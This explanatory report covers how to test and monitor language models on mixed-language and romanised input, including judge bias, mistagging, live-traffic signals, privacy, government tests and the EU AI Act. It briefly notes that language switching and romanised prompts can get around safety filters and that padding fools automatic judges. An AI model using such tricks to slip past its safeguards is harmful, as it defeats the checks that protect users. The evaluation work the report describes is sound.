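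Judges that score answers on a fixed scale can hide from an operator that one language group is getting worse answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The judges generally gave higher scores to languages with less training data. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least favoured languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French and Italian near the bottom. A Hindi answer that was half a point worse than its French counterpart could therefore get the same score.

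The usual way of validating a judge misses bias between languages because it checks only whether the judge prefers the better of two answers in the same language. In the safety part of the test, one judge preferred the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with one pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

Setting a separate pass mark for each language would help if the system could identify the language reliably. Zhou and colleagues wrote prompts with Hindi content inside an English frame, and a standard detector labelled 44% of them as English. The judge's pass mark was lower for English than for Hindi, so 75% of the mixed prompts passed instead of the intended 50%. This demonstration used one judge and one style of mixing, but it shows how wrong language labels can undo the benefit of separate pass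 marks.

Other tests cover languages separately rather than mixed. In *BabelJudge* (2026), swapping the order of two Swahili answers left the judge model's verdict unchanged only 48% of the time. Padding an answer with redundant text fooled the judge in 25% of Hindi cases and 7.5% of English ones. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether judges reach the same verdict on the same content in different languages, using a version of kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but it reached at most 0.54 on yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 on grades.

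*CodeMixBench* (2025) reports a more encouraging result of 91.4% agreement when researchers reviewed a GPT model's ratings of 20 mixed-language sentences for each language pair. The paper calculates agreement from the average percentage difference between ratings, so a 4 from the model and a 5 from a person would count as 80% agreement. If most sentences deserve similar ratings, even a judge that gave them all the same score would do well by this measure.

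The direction of a judge's bias also varies by language. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o rate its own translations in 15 languages and compared its ratings with people's. GPT-4o was stricter than people were in 14 of the languages, by up to 1.3 points out of 5, but more lenient in Japanese. Applying one correction to all languages would therefore make some ratings less accurate.

Researchers often use automatic judges without checking them adequately. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges. Eight did not report comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings or reference answers, or testing whether the judge was consistent with itself. Three of those eight used the judge on text in languages with little training data. Other papers checked the judge only in English, where it was least likely to fail.

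An operator can avoid much of this by writing test items that a program can mark, such as a label, a date or a tool call. For free text, Gupta and colleagues recommend checking the judge against bilingual people's ratings, and it makes sense to check each written form separately. If bilingual raters mark 200 answers in one form and agree with the judge on 90% of them, the true agreement rate is probably within about four points of that.

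### Monitoring live traffic

A paired test covers only the messages the operator included, and live traffic keeps changing, so the model also needs monitoring in use. There the operator has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, broken down by group, because live messages come without paired versions or correct labels.

Monitoring mixed-language input requires a tag on each message. A useful tag lists every language detected, records which scripts the message contains, and has a value for "unknown". It should also record the versions of the model, the prompt and the safety filter, because otherwise operators cannot link a change in quality to an update.

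The most promising signal is the share of answers that ask for more information. In *Script Gap*, the models labelled 25.2% of romanised non-emergency messages "insufficient information", about twice the native-script rate. If answers in live traffic differed as much, about 150 messages from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, without anyone labelling them. But the rate for English messages was 20.2%, so an operator who compared romanised messages only with English ones would have seen a much smaller difference.

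Refusals are easy to count by group, but a higher rate isn't always a fault, since one group may include more harmful requests. To check, the operator can send the system harmless prompts in each written form and see whether the same groups still get more refusals.

Repeated questions could reveal failures that the system doesn't register. In Nepal, some users of a health chatbot switched to English after a poor reply, so a question asked again in another language is a warning sign. Bilingual people also switch for no particular reason, so the operator should look for the same question rather than any change of language. A rise in hand-offs to staff for romanised messages may mean that the system fails on them more often, while a fall may mean that those users have given up rather than that the system has improved. Counting how many of them, and how many other users, never write again would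 help to show why hand-offs fell.

After every update, the operator should replay a fixed set of paired prompts. McNemar's test can compare the old and new versions of the system, just as it compares two scripts. Replaying also helps with groups too small to monitor through live traffic, because the operator can write as many test items for them as it needs. The set will gradually become less useful if the items leak into training data or if developers keep adjusting the system to pass it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing items.

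The cost of testing is modest. Kabir and colleagues spent $117.42 to collect 36,882 labels and 24,318 free-text answers, and $103.40 of that went to automatic judging. They ran one of the six models on their own machines and paid to use the other five. A replay that a program can mark would cost far less than one that needs a judge.

People still have to read a sample of real answers. The sample should be random within each group, because reviewing only flagged answers would miss mistakes stated confidently. It should also include a similar number of answers from each group, or reviewers will spend most of their time on the largest one.

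Researchers have tested some of these practices more thoroughly than others, and no published study seems to have tried any of the signals as a live alarm for people who mix languages.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Testing the same items in several written forms | Used in several studies; exposed large gaps |
| Having native speakers check rewritten items | Used in several studies, though Kabir and colleagues omitted it |
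| Checking automatic judges in each written form | Recommended; studies of judges show why it is needed |
| Tracking "insufficient information" answers by group | Revealed a gap in stored messages; untested as a live alarm |
| Tracking refusals, repeated questions and hand-offs by group | Recommended only |
| Replaying paired prompts after each update | Recommended only, though the paired comparison itself is well tested |
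| Reviewing samples of live answers | Used in health services; untested as a way to compare written forms |

### Wrong tags and privacy

Even a few wrong tags can hide a gap when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose that a service answers 80% of 900 English messages correctly and 70% of 100 mixed ones. The tagger labels 44% of the mixed messages as English, as in Zhou and colleagues' demonstration, and 5% of the English messages as mixed. The group tagged "mixed" then has 56 mixed messages and 45 English ones, and its score is

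$$\frac{56 \times 70 + 45 \times 80}{101} \approx 74.5$$

The group tagged "English" scores about 79.5, so the gap appears to be 5 points instead of 10. The 5% error causes most of this shrinkage, because the English group is so large. If staff check some of the tags by hand and find that only 55% of the messages tagged "mixed" really are, the operator can estimate that the true score on mixed messages is near 70. This estimate assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to how hard a message is to answer, but they may well be related, since a mixed message with more English in it is easier both to answer and to mistake for English.

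Tags also create a privacy risk, because a label such as "romanised Punjabi" can suggest where the writer's family comes from. EU data protection law gives special protection to data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. Language isn't a protected category, but a profile of someone's languages might reveal their origin, especially when combined with a name or location.

An operator can reduce the risk by tagging messages rather than people, deleting the tags after counting them, and publishing no figures for very small groups. These precautions make monitoring harder, because the system has to link a person's messages, at least within a conversation, to detect a repeated question, and staff need the original message or recording to investigate a failure. Asking some users for permission to keep their messages for testing is a reasonable compromise, although those who agree may not be typical.

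### Official tests, providers and the law

Government testing has covered many languages but has largely avoided mixing them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise by public bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK, the EU and five other countries. They translated over 6,000 prompts from English and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, with acceptable responses within about 10 to 15% of the English results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reported on the exercise in February 2025, so the models tested are now old.

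The report on the exercise treats mixed input mainly as a defect. Vij and colleagues warn that English names left in translated prompts can create mixed text and make a safety test less effective. That concern is sensible for a test of one language at a time, but it leaves out people who mix languages when they write. The models produced mixed-language replies in every language except English and French.

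Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has publicised the risk more directly. Its *Redefining AI Safety* (2026) quotes a university researcher who says that switching languages within a prompt can get around safeguards. IMDA's first public testing exercise looked for stereotypes in English and regional languages, but *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later one about data leaks from AI applications. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026). Such a standard would be a natural place to require testing in several written forms.

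The Frontier Model Forum's brief, from July 2026, is the most explicit industry document on mixed-language input. It lists mixed-language prompts and romanised text as ways to defeat safety filters, and recommends reporting results by language and, where relevant, by dialect or script instead of as a single overall score. But it contains no results for any company's model. It concerns weapons and cyberattacks, so it doesn't address ordinary errors, such as giving a customer a wrong answer about a refund. The Forum cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, which recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages. The Forum's summary of the commitments doesn't mention mixed-language or romanised text.

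Companies' multilingual scores don't necessarily cover mixed-language input. OpenAI's MMMLU, for example, consists of exam questions that people translated from English, with each version in a single language. A high Hindi score is useful evidence that a model handles Hindi well in its native script, but the test doesn't measure how well it handles romanised Hindi or Hindi mixed with another language.

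The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used for emergency healthcare triage. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from its interaction with people. Other articles require sufficiently representative test data, information about performance for specific groups where appropriate, and monitoring after release.

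None of these provisions mentions mixed-language or romanised input, and Article 15 sets no minimum score. Arguably, a triage service whose users often romanise Arabic needs romanised Arabic in its test data to meet the requirement that the data be representative, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly. An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

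Under the Act's original timetable, the duties applied to triage systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check which date is in force.
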